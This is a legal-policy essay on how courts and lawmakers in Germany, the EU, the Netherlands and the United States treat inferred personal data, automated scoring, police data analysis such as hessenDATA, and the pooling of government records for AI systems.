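The 1987 chamber was right to ask about real conditions rather than every theoretical possibility, and the EDPB now takes a similar approach to AI models. The chamber's answer still holds for a file that stays inside a well-guarded statistical office. It is a poor precedent for text that anyone can download, since the knowledge needed to identify someone may now take only a few dollars and a few minutes to obtain. For cases in between, someone has to test the actual data and repeat the test when better models appear.

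### How EU courts treat inferred facts

On 1 August 2022 the Court of Justice extended the GDPR's protection of sensitive data to facts that someone could deduce from other data. The head of a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania had refused to submit a declaration of private interests. An ethics commission would have published parts of it online, including the name of his spouse or partner. The court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data because the name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation.

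In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court added that the GDPR's general prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct or the company was looking for it. In October 2024 it held that online pharmacy orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. So a language model's wrong guess that somebody has depression can fall under the prohibition.

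This breadth makes the prohibition hard to enforce consistently, since with enough deduction almost any shopping list or address counts as sensitive. Yet the GDPR's list of sensitive categories is fixed, and it includes health, religion and sexual orientation but not debt, reliability at work or the likelihood of a divorce.

Article 22 separately gives people the right not to face a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or they have explicitly agreed. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to banks. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a rejected applicant could get no explanation, since the agency would not have to give one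 and the bank does not know how the score is calculated. A company that sells AI ratings therefore cannot avoid Article 22 simply because a customer's employee signs the final letter.

Fifteen months later, on 27 February 2025, the Court decided what the explanation has to include. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she could demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

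The provider of a language model can meet this demand by changing the applicant's postcode or occupation, running the model again and reporting whether the score changes. Asking the model to explain itself is much less reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged a writer's age, their confidence was poorly calibrated, and their explanations did not correct the mistake.

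### Whether the law should require inferences to be reasonable

Most inferences neither fall into a listed category nor lead directly to an automated decision, but they may still be personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper are personal data. In 2014, however, it had refused to treat the legal analysis in an immigration file as the applicant's personal data, partly because the purpose of data protection law is not to check whether officials decide correctly.

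The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt concluded in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects inferences less well than the data people provide. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify why the source data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and why the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

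The proposal would suit a credit agency, which makes the same kind of prediction about millions of people and can document its method. It suits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because the developer does not know in advance whom users will ask about or what they will ask. Companies would also object that justifying their methods would expose trade secrets. Journalists and researchers draw unwelcome conclusions about people too, so the right would need exceptions for freedom of expression.

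A harder objection is that an inference can be reliable and still do harm. An employer may correctly guess from shopping data that an employee is pregnant. More accurate inferences would make this harm more likely, so the protection has to come from the requirement that the data source and the use be acceptable. But someone must make the moral judgment about what is acceptable. A legislature could address this more clearly by banning employers from using such guesses, as discrimination law partly does. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right would be most valuable where no such ban exists and people disagree about what is fair.

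### Where rules on collection lose their hold

The 1983 safeguards took effect when an official asked a question. If a model infers a tenant's debts from her email about a broken boiler, no one asks her a question, and she may never learn of the inference.

Other people's data can also expose a person. As d'Entremont and colleagues point out, the Commission's rules for Google's search data protect the people who search but not the people they search for. Anyone who looks up a neighbour's name along with an illness leaves a record about the neighbour. Publishing the Lithuanian declaration would likewise have exposed the partner of the person required to file it. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on anonymisation include a test of whether someone could infer specific and meaningful information about an identifiable person, but according to d'Entremont and colleagues, the Commission's measures do not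 explicitly cover inferences.

Under the GDPR, a landlord processes an applicant's personal data when he asks a model about her by name, so he needs a lawful ground and must normally tell her. The duty to tell her is weak in practice, because she can hardly enforce it if he keeps quiet. The GDPR may not apply at all to a jealous former partner who uses an agent to investigate her anonymous account, since it exempts purely personal and household activities. If he publishes what he finds, he loses that exemption.

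### Checking a particular inference

An assessor can still examine the inference itself. Suppose that a letting agency has a language model read applicants' emails and predict who will fall behind with the rent. (Police forces that draw inferences from linked files face further conditions.)

Like the judges in 1983, the assessor should start with how the information will be used. If the agency only wants to know how many tenants may need advice, it can delete the individual predictions once it has a total. If it uses them to reject people, it needs a precise purpose, a legal basis and a list of everyone who sees the result. It must also justify using emails written to arrange a viewing when it could ask for proof of income.

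The agency's headline figure is not enough to judge the model's accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 applicants would fall behind on payments, and the model flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950, it is right about 895 applicants. The agency can advertise it as 90 per cent accurate, yet 95 of the 135 people it flags, or 70 per cent, would have paid on time. With the same error rates, that share rises as the trait becomes rarer.

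The assessor should also ask how the agency knows the true answers, and how often simple guessing would have been right. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), models tried to infer 2,166 details. Their first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and one of their first three was right 94.3 per cent of the time. For how often a person received emotional support, the first guess was right in only 39.6 per cent of cases, but one of the first three was right in 81.1 per cent, largely because there were few possible answers. An average can also hide unequal error rates. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a test of eleven models in which accuracy at attributing quotations differed sharply by race and gender.

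An applicant can contest a prediction only if she knows about it and the agency has kept a copy. The assessor can run the same email through the system ten times. If the answer changes, the agency has no stable judgment to defend and should not rely on the prediction. An employee must also have the authority and time to overrule the system. If staff follow its prediction in almost every case, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the prediction itself counts as the decision.

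The last check is how the prediction affects the applicant, whether it is right or wrong. If it is wrong, she may lose the flat, and if several agencies buy the same system, they may all turn her down for the same mistake. A correct prediction may reveal an illness or a separation that explains her debts. All four checks apply even if she wrote nothing herself and the model relied on a former landlord's complaint about her.

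## Testing police data analysis against the ruling

The rules of the 1983 census judgment apply most directly to state authorities that keep files on named people, such as the police. Several German forces now use automated data analysis, software that links separate police databases and searches them for connections between people, places and events. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on two state laws that allowed this analysis. The 2023 judgment contains a detailed test for such laws, and German parliaments have since passed or debated many more.

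### How a bystander's name comes up

Hesse was the first Land to buy such software. In 2017 it acquired Gotham, a product of the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A year later the state parliament passed a law for it, § 25a of the police act. A search runs roughly like this:

1. The platform copies records from the police databases and updates them at regular intervals.
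2. It links entries that seem to concern the same person, telephone, car or address.
3. An officer enters a name, a number or a place.
4. The software shows the linked entries, and the officer can follow the links further.
5. The officer decides whether a connection is a reason to investigate somebody.

Suppose a woman reports a stolen bicycle and leaves her phone number. Two years later officers seize a drug dealer's phone, which contains her number because she once sold him a sofa. Neither entry would attract attention in its own file. On the platform, a search for the dealer can bring up her name, her address and the bicycle report.

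According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), hessenDATA drew automatically on three police databases and also on call records, the contents of seized phones and police telexes. Officers could add data from other Länder or from social networks if the law allowed it in that case. One of the three databases was the case management system, which records complaints, investigations and traffic accidents, so it includes data on victims, witnesses and drivers. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in this system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since a person became involved as soon as the police documented anything about them.

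Some data sources are even broader. In a radio cell query, the police ask a phone company which phones connected to a particular mast. The federal data protection commissioner said that each query delivers about 100,000 pieces of data, and in Hesse two years of such data were accessible.

By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. They used it to avert a danger in 2,000 of these cases and to take precautions against serious crime in the other 12,000. The Court's objections concerned the precautionary use. Hamburg had copied most of Hesse's law in 2019 but had never applied it.

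### Why linking lawful files needs a new justification

Hesse's government stressed that the software analysed only data the police had already obtained lawfully. The judges held, for two reasons, that the analysis still restricts the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data it processes.

The police use the data beyond the occasion for which they collected it, so the law has to respect purpose limitation, including the 2016 test for new uses. The analysis can also produce knowledge that was in none of the files. The judges acknowledged that detectives have always combined information from different sources. But purpose limitation dates from a time when people did this work themselves, and their time limited what they could find out. The police buy the software to remove that limit. It can reconstruct someone's movements and relationships and come close to a full personality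 profile, so purpose limitation may no longer be enough protection.

The woman whose bicycle was missing gave the police her number so they could call her if they found it. Even if they could lawfully keep the number, they would need a separate justification for using it to identify her as a drug dealer's contact.

### What makes an analysis more or less serious

According to the judges, how seriously data analysis intrudes on people's rights depends mainly on the kind and amount of data and on the method, all of which parliament can control.

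| Feature | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Suspects and their close contacts | Victims, witnesses and bystanders too |
| Sources | Police files that an officer adds for one case | Other authorities' files, automatic feeds, an internet connection |
| Origin of the data | Ordinary police work | Bugged homes, hacked computers, tapped phones |
| Search | Starts from a known name or number | Looks for statistical oddities without a lead |
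| Result | A match, or a dangerous place | A rating of how dangerous a person is |
| Access | A few trained officers with defined purposes | Many users |

The police have a stronger case if the computer compares a person's data within seconds, finds nothing and triggers no further action, because the intrusion is then less serious.

The judges assessed what the laws permitted, even where the police did much less or the technology could not yet do it. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to rule out intelligent algorithms, but the judges saw no significant difference. Since neither law limited the data or the methods, the judges concluded that the police could create "comprehensive profiles of persons, groups and circles with a single click".

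### How much danger a law must require

The more serious the analysis, the stronger the grounds the police need for it:

| Analysis the law allows | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious: broad data or far-reaching methods | An identifiable danger *and* a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious: parliament has narrowed data and methods | An identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, *or* a particularly weighty interest with a lower degree of danger |
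| No deeper insight than officers could gain slowly by hand, or only a search for dangerous places | Purpose limitation may be enough, but the police still need some reason for the search |

An identifiable danger is a lower threshold than a specific danger, in which harm is already sufficiently likely. Facts must indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and that it involves particular people whom the police know well enough to direct the measure at them. If two known men have bought detonators and photographed the entrances of a Christmas market, the police can meet this requirement. A general warning that attacks are more likely in December is not enough.

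For data analysis, the Hesse and Hamburg laws required only a "justified individual case" and the aim of preventing an offence for which the police may tap phones. Hesse's ministry explained that officers in practice started from a suspected past crime and asked whether similar ones would follow. At the hearing, it emerged that for some fields of crime officers always assumed they would. The list of offences also included preparatory acts, which can be punishable before anyone is in danger. The judges found that both laws fell well short of the threshold.

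### Self-learning systems

The judges discussed AI separately because a self-learning system can refine the profiles that officers give it or create new ones. Officers may then be unable to trace how it reached a result, and courts and data protection officers cannot correct errors that nobody can find. The judges also saw a risk that outsiders could manipulate or access data unnoticed if the software came from a private company or a foreign state.

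The Court allows the police to use such AI systems only if special procedural safeguards make up for the loss of control. If parliament wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the law must expressly exclude these systems.

### What the Court ordered and what it left open

The judges declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse's stay in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under certain conditions. The police had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state, and explain in writing why the data was suitable. The analysis could not include data from tapped phones, undercover officers or similarly intrusive measures.

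The ruling did not affect the 2,000 yearly cases in which the police wanted to avert a danger, and it did not prohibit Palantir's software. The judges did not examine the rules on transparency, the safeguards for AI or whether the police respected purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued these points in enough detail. They also did not decide whether parliament must still restrict data and methods if it sets the strict threshold from the start, which matters for the federal bills of 2026.

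### A procedure for assessing a draft law

An assessor can turn the judgment into seven questions:

1. What does the wording allow? Current practice, ministers' assurances and the limits of today's software do not count.
2. Whose data can enter, and from which sources? If the text names no datasets, assume all of them.
3. Which methods and results does it allow? Check for open-ended searches, ratings of people and self-learning systems.
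4. How serious is the analysis on these answers, and does the law require the matching degree of danger? Check that a preparatory offence alone does not meet the threshold.
5. Can the police actually keep purposes apart? They need to label data from intrusive measures before the analysis, which nobody was doing in Hesse in 2022.
6. Has parliament set the basic limits on data and methods itself? The police may settle technical details only if they publish them.
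7. Who checks? Officers have to give written reasons for including particular datasets, and independent data protection officers need to review cases, at least at random.

If the answer to the fourth question is no, parliament can either raise the threshold or narrow the data and methods.

### What a 99 per cent accurate tool would flag

False alarms, which outnumbered correct predictions in the letting agency example, are another reason for the danger threshold. Suppose the police run a tool on one million people, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The tool flags 99 per cent of the planners and clears 99 per cent of everyone else.

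In a population of one million, the analysis flags 99 of the 100 planners and 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Fewer than one in 100 of the 10,098 people on the list is a planner. If checking each name took an officer one day, checking the whole list would take 46 officers a working year of 220 days.

Now suppose facts point to a particular plot, and the police search only 1,000 people around the known suspects, ten of whom are involved. The same tool flags about ten people correctly and ten wrongly, so about half the people it flags are involved. To reach the same share in the search of a million people, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. Running the tool again would help little, since the same misleading records would probably produce the same mistakes.

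hessenDATA did not work like this, at least as the ministry described it, because officers started from a case. But § 25a would have allowed it.

### New state laws and the complaints against them

Hesse and Hamburg revised their provisions, and Bäuerle describes a subsequent wave of federal and state legislation in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026). Germany's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to follow the ruling in laws on the intelligence services as well as the police (DSK, *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!*, 2023).

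Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that on the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised to take full account of it in a legal basis for VeRA, the state's own Palantir system. Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), a draft from July of that year, aimed to merge previously unconnected police data on one searchable platform. Such a law needs particular scrutiny on the second question above, because the platform is meant to include as much data as possible.

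In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why parliaments make so little use of the options the Court gave them, above all the choice of datasets. Their criticism is fair as policy, but a law that permits the use of broad data is not unconstitutional for that reason alone if its threshold is high enough.

Bäuerle reported in September 2026 that two of the new laws already faced constitutional complaints. GFF, a civil rights group that brings test cases, filed one against Bavaria's law in July 2025. GFF had won the Hesse case with other groups, including the Humanistische Union.

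The Court could still add requirements in response to an older complaint. In October 2022, before the judgment, GFF (2022) challenged § 23(6) of North Rhine-Westphalia's police act, which lets the police merge, compare and analyse data automatically. GFF objects that the law lacks sufficient rules on how long the police may keep the merged data and does not secure the data's quality. As a fallback, it argues that the law breaches the standards for electronic profiling. Under the Court's 2006 decision on the search for sleepers, profiling requires a specific danger, so accepting this argument would set a higher threshold than the 2023 judgment did.

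### The federal bills

In April 2026 the federal government presented three bills. One covers data analysis by the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police. Another, which the Bundestag published as a companion, covers the Federal Criminal Police's work against international terrorism. The third, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would add a § 98e to the code of criminal procedure that would allow analysis across separate investigations.

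By the first reading in July, opponents had collected over 167,000 signatures, according to Baack (2026), in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*. The interior committee heard experts on 21 September. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reports that experts considered the bills unconstitutional, but the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) records opinions from approval to complete rejection. On 20 October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still called the powers "planned". (Both chambers did approve new powers for the Federal Police on 25 September, but Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) concerns a separate reform.)

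The main provision for the Federal Criminal Police is § 9b in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). It fares unevenly under the seven questions:

| Question | What § 9b provides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Everything the agency may access for its tasks | Hardly any limit |
| Outside sources | No direct link to the internet or non-police registers, but officers may add the results of targeted queries | Some limit |
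| Methods | Linking, classifying, weighting and statistics, with no exclusion of self-learning systems | Hardly any limit |
| Danger, for prevention | Facts suggest that a person will soon commit a listed offence of a recognisable kind against life, liberty, the state or important property | Close to the Court's wording |
| Approval | The agency's president, a deputy, or a staff member qualified as a judge | No court involved |
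| Written reasons for the choice of data | No express duty | Missing |
| Deletion of merged data | No period of its own | Missing |

Because the bill sets so few limits on data and methods, the analysis counts as a serious interference and must meet the strict threshold. For crime prevention, § 9b comes close to that threshold, so the argument that defeated Hesse's law will not simply work again. The bill is still weak in one respect, because the listed offences include preparatory acts. It requires that the offence be directed against life or another important interest, but it leaves out the judges' 2023 requirement that this interest already be in identifiable danger.

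Those who object to the breadth of the data would have to persuade the Court on the question it left open. They can argue that a threshold restricts when the police may search but does not protect a witness whose record is included in every search. The government can answer that the Court treated a threshold and limits on breadth as alternatives, so parliament may choose between them.

§ 9b also allows analysis to solve past crimes, which the 2023 judgment did not cover. The suspected offence must be one for which police may tap phones, and it must be serious in the particular case. The Court's temporary rules for Hesse used the shorter list of offences for which police may hack into computers, but the judges said these rules did not bind lawmakers.

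The bill goes furthest on AI in a separate paragraph, which would let the Federal Criminal Police train software, including self-learning systems, on the personal data it holds. The agency could do this if it needs unaltered data or could anonymise the data only with disproportionate effort. It could also pass the data to companies for this purpose if their staff are bound to secrecy. The paragraph excludes only data from bugged homes and hacked devices. § 9b forbids the agency to send data to other bodies for analysis, but a company could still receive the same files to train the software.

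Training does not require an identifiable danger. Defenders of training can compare it with statistics, but the police will use the finished system on individuals, and the system may have memorised details of victims or witnesses.

### Faster searches or a permanent pool

The police have a serious case for data analysis. The government argues that officers must evaluate data as fast as possible after an attack, and that files nobody has compared can contain connections between offences, people and places. Hesse pointed to the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had exposed failures in how police forces shared information. The detectives' association BDK (2026) adds that offenders now plan and commit crimes digitally, in networks that cross borders. In 2023 the judges accepted that the software was suitable and that no milder means worked equally well. Opponents are therefore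 unlikely to win in court by arguing that the police could manage without it.

The state is partly responsible for its scattered databases, however. A July 2026 paper from the Bundestag calls the reform of police IT overdue and says the delay frustrates investigators. Better databases would not remove the legal problem, because a single well-organised database would still pool the same people's data.

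Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the data pool is unconstitutional even before anyone searches it. It permanently combines data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders, and the laws set neither a time limit nor a threshold for storing it. The Court's October 2024 ruling on the Federal Criminal Police supports him, because it required both a time limit and a threshold for precautionary storage in the police's shared information network. Hesse's platform synchronised with its source databases, so data deleted there also disappeared from the platform, but this answers the objection only if the sources have proper deadlines and the police keep to them.

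The government could also defend § 9b by pointing to its wording, which lets the agency merge data only if facts point to a listed offence. Read strictly, this condition rules out a standing pool of merged data. But the bill budgets for permanent operation, and § 9b lacks the deletion rule in the neighbouring provision on matching faces with internet pictures. That provision requires the police to delete the data immediately afterwards unless it yields a lead. Parliament could add a similar rule to § 9b.

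Rohrbach (2026) objects in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills leave discrimination, human control and legal remedies unresolved. If officers stop people in one district twice as often as elsewhere, its residents will have more entries, more links and a greater chance of appearing in a search, even if they commit no more crimes. The bill requires the agency to prevent "discriminatory algorithms" but does not specify how to test for them, and in this example the error comes from the records. The judges also thought that automation could reduce discrimination, but the police would have to measure whether it does.

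Critics disagree about what is wrong with depending on Palantir. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, Kelber (2026), a former federal data protection commissioner, calls for open systems that independent experts can check and that are subject only to European law. In *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue that a European supplier would not solve the problem, because any proprietary system changes police work from within and can remove bureaucratic delays that serve as a check on power.

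Bavaria had the research organisation Fraunhofer review the source code of VeRA. A review can find a hidden way into the data, but it does not help a force that can no longer work without the product. The federal bill names no supplier and budgets 20.7 million euros for licences, operation and maintenance in 2027, rising to 27 million by 2030. Under the 2023 test, dependence on a supplier matters if the supplier's secrecy stops officials from finding errors or tracing how the software made a connection, but dependence by itself does not make a law invalid.

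### What the EU's AI Act adds

Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk under the AI Act. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before using such a system, authorities must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and they must assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties would fill some of the gaps the 2023 judgment left in safeguards for AI.

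They do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as police software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Under the Act as passed in 2024, authorities also have until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems they already use, unless the design changes significantly. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.

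The Act covers only AI and may not cover software that merely follows search rules written by people, while the constitutional test applies to both. The Act also gives the police no power to analyse data and does not set how much danger there must be before they search, so Hesse could have met all the Act's duties and still lost in 2023.

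## Testing the pooling of government records for AI

Tax, welfare and immigration offices join their files, as police forces do. They do so partly because software that ranks or selects people needs the facts about a person in one place, and those facts are usually spread across several offices. The 1983 objection to § 9 of the Census Act, which let authorities pass data given for one purpose to other offices, applies at this stage, before anyone chooses an AI model. In the American cases below, matching names and numbers alone caused harm.

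### Five questions for a pooling plan

Suppose a German city wants to join housing benefit files, school attendance records and children's health checks, and train a model to rank families by the risk of neglect. An assessor can ask:

1. What did people give the data for? Parents reported their income to get housing benefit. Looking for neglect is a new purpose, so the city needs a statute that names it.
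2. Which offices will receive the data? If the plan mentions only "partner bodies", nobody can foresee who will see the ranking, and the plan fails as § 9(2) did.
3. Can an office use the result against the person? The youth welfare office can ask a court to take a child away. A promise to use the ranking only for offers of help does not remove that power.
4. Does a common identifier link the records? If the city joins its files by a number that tax offices and insurers also use, anyone who obtains copies of those other files can join them too.
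5. Who can check? Somebody independent has to examine the data and the model before the city uses them, and families must be able to find out their ranking and contest it.

In Germany, these questions follow from constitutional requirements. Elsewhere they only help identify weaknesses in a plan, because Dutch and American courts apply other law.

### What pooling can improve

*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Identifikationsnummer in die öffentliche Verwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, für Bau und Heimat, 2020), the interior ministry's draft law on linking registers, cites an estimate of about 220 separate registers in Germany. Their records contradict one another, and offices keep asking people for facts that another office already has.

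Under the "once only" principle, parents who apply for child benefit would not have to send a birth certificate, because the benefits office could fetch it from the registry office. A Bundestag committee report defended a common identifier by arguing that the offices must know for certain whose certificate it is.

That is a serious argument. If 83 million people's dates of birth were spread evenly over 80 years, about 2,800 people would share each date. If one in a hundred were called Müller, each date would have about 28 Müllers, and an office that relied on surname and date of birth could easily put one Müller's pension contributions in another's file.

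Pooling can also expose fraud, for example when two people claim benefits as single householders but live together. And a state with reliable registers can take a census without questioning everyone.

But these benefits need very different amounts of pooling. Fetching a birth certificate takes one transfer, when the parents make a request. Searching for fraud means joining the files of many people who have done nothing wrong. Even if the convenience of fetching certificates justifies a general identifier, the government still has to justify joining files to search for fraud.

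### Germany's general identification number

In January 2021 the Bundestag passed a law that turns the tax number, issued to every resident since 2007, into a general identification number for 56 important registers. According to the Humanistische Union's *Das Registermodernisierungsgesetz ist der entscheidende Schritt zum gläsernen Menschen*, officials could use the number to combine health data, debtors' register entries and unemployment benefit claims.

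As safeguards, the law limits use of the identification number, in principle, to providing public services and taking a register-based census. Transfers between different areas of administration must pass through an intermediary, and people are supposed to be able to see online which offices have exchanged their data.

In its 1983 census judgment, the Constitutional Court mentioned such a number only as one kind of link that would change its assessment of the census. Opponents go too far when they say that the court ruled it out. The Humanistische Union's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen das Registermodernisierungsgesetz*, on a constitutional complaint against the law, treats the number as the kind of personal identifier that the judgment prohibited.

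The German text, as quoted in the Humanistische Union's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Identifikationsnummer*, refers to *unbeschränkte* (unlimited) linking. The Court's English translation omits the word, so its readers may think that even limited linking would have changed the result.

Supporters can therefore argue that the constitution forbids comprehensive profiles, not the number itself, and that a law allowing only specified transfers does not permit unlimited linking. Critics can answer that the judges asked what would be *possible*. Once every register contains the same number, anyone with copies of two registers can join them, even if the law forbids it.

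The critics' better argument is that the number is unnecessary because less intrusive methods exist. Austria gives each person a separate code for each area of administration. A central authority derives the codes from the person's basic number with a secret key, so a tax official cannot work out the same person's health code. The free-market FDP told the committee in Berlin that there were several workable alternatives, and cited the census judgment against the tax number.

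With a single number for all 56 registers, somebody could directly join any of the 1,540 possible pairs (56 × 55 / 2). If the registers were divided evenly into seven areas with a code each, only 196 pairs would share a code. Supporters of the single number can reply that the tax number already existed and that new codes would take time to introduce, but both points are mostly about the effort required.

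Germany's Federal Fiscal Court rejected a test case over the original tax number in 2012, accepting the government's view that the number was merely an internal *Ordnungsmerkmal*, a marker for ordering files. The Humanistische Union's *Behördeninternes Ordnungsmerkmal oder Personenkennzeichen* complains that the court never explained how such a marker differs from a personal identifier. The 1983 judges had warned about both, referring to a uniform identifier "or some other kind of structural markers" in the Federal Constitutional Court's translation, so calling the tax number a marker does not answer their warning. The 2012 decision is also weak support for the 2021 law, because it predates the number's use across registers.

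The Federal President has signed the law, and it is taking effect in stages, according to the Humanistische Union's *Verwaltungsmodernisierung und Datenschutz sind kein Widerspruch*. The GDPR lets each member state set conditions for a national identification number, so the German constitution still matters.

### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. It had a statutory basis from 2014. Local councils, the tax office, benefit agencies and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to run a project, usually in a particular neighbourhood.

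A foundation merged their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software then gave people points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged everyone above a threshold. Rare circumstances can be innocent, so giving them more points needed good evidence. The codes protected people the software did not flag, but the foundation decoded the flagged records and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whom to report as worth investigating.

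Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the system. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges applied Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology for it. They also found the law's purposes specific enough.

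The system failed mainly on the fifth question. The law did not disclose the indicators, the method or how the method had been validated. The state's lawyers called the model a simple decision tree, but the judges could not verify this. They also could not see how a person could contest a risk report, or how someone the system had cleared could know that their data had been used lawfully. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and without access to the model, the judges could not tell whether it linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background.

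The law listed 17 categories of data, including debts, education and health insurance status. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. Each office checked only whether its own files were necessary. Like the German microcensus test of 1969, these checks did not cover what the files could reveal together. No independent body assessed the combination before a project began, and the national steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in finding fraud.

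The court declared the provisions on the SyRI scoring system to have no binding effect, but did not prohibit risk profiles. It also left in place Section 64 of the same act, so the participating offices kept their legal basis for exchanging data to fight fraud.

The government did not appeal. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a separate law on data processing by partnerships of authorities, which opponents called "Super SyRI". The law took effect in 2025 and allows named partnerships, mainly those fighting organised and financial crime, to pool and analyse data. Its scope is wider than SyRI's, and the Hague ruling does not decide whether its safeguards are sufficient.

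### Tax, Social Security and voter records in the United States

The United States has no general constitutional right like the one Germany recognised in 1983, so objectors rely mainly on statutes that restrict particular kinds of data. Congress restricted the sharing of tax data after the Watergate scandal. Under one exception, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give officials a taxpayer's address for a non-tax criminal investigation. The officials must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation and must supply the person's name and address.

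In 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. ICE sent a file on about 1.28 million people and received 47,289 addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). In nine out of ten of these cases, the IRS had matched names and taxpayer numbers without checking the address that ICE supplied. The IRS accepted any address field that contained a five- or nine-digit number. A district judge observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345", as Thomson Reuters reported in *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*.

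The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in February 2026 that the agreement probably complied with the statute, whose text allows the release of addresses on a valid request. But on 8 September it upheld an injunction against the matching procedure, partly because ICE did not have to supply a real address and partly because the data did not go only to officials working on the case. One ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the procedure involved no "individual review".

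An assessor should therefore look at both the rules and the procedure. In the Hesse police case, German judges found the law itself too broad. In the IRS case, the appeals court found the rules narrow enough, but the software did not follow them.

The injunction in Washington stops the IRS from releasing more addresses outside the statute's conditions. A court in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), from using the addresses they already had. The government appealed, and the appeals court scheduled argument for 7 October 2026.

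The second dispute concerns SAVE, a DHS system that states had long used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In 2025 the government added records on US-born citizens, connected it to Social Security data and allowed bulk searches. States could then run whole voter lists through it, and they checked more than 67 million registered voters, according to Democracy Docket's *Appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS voter purge database*.

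On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded system, holding that Congress had expressly prohibited the government from centralising Americans' personal data (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). The ruling rested partly on the government's concession that the Social Security Act forbids giving the data to DHS. The government disputed this only later, according to the court's order refusing to suspend the decision (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026, *League of Women Voters v. DHS*). The June ruling is therefore weaker authority on that point than it appears.

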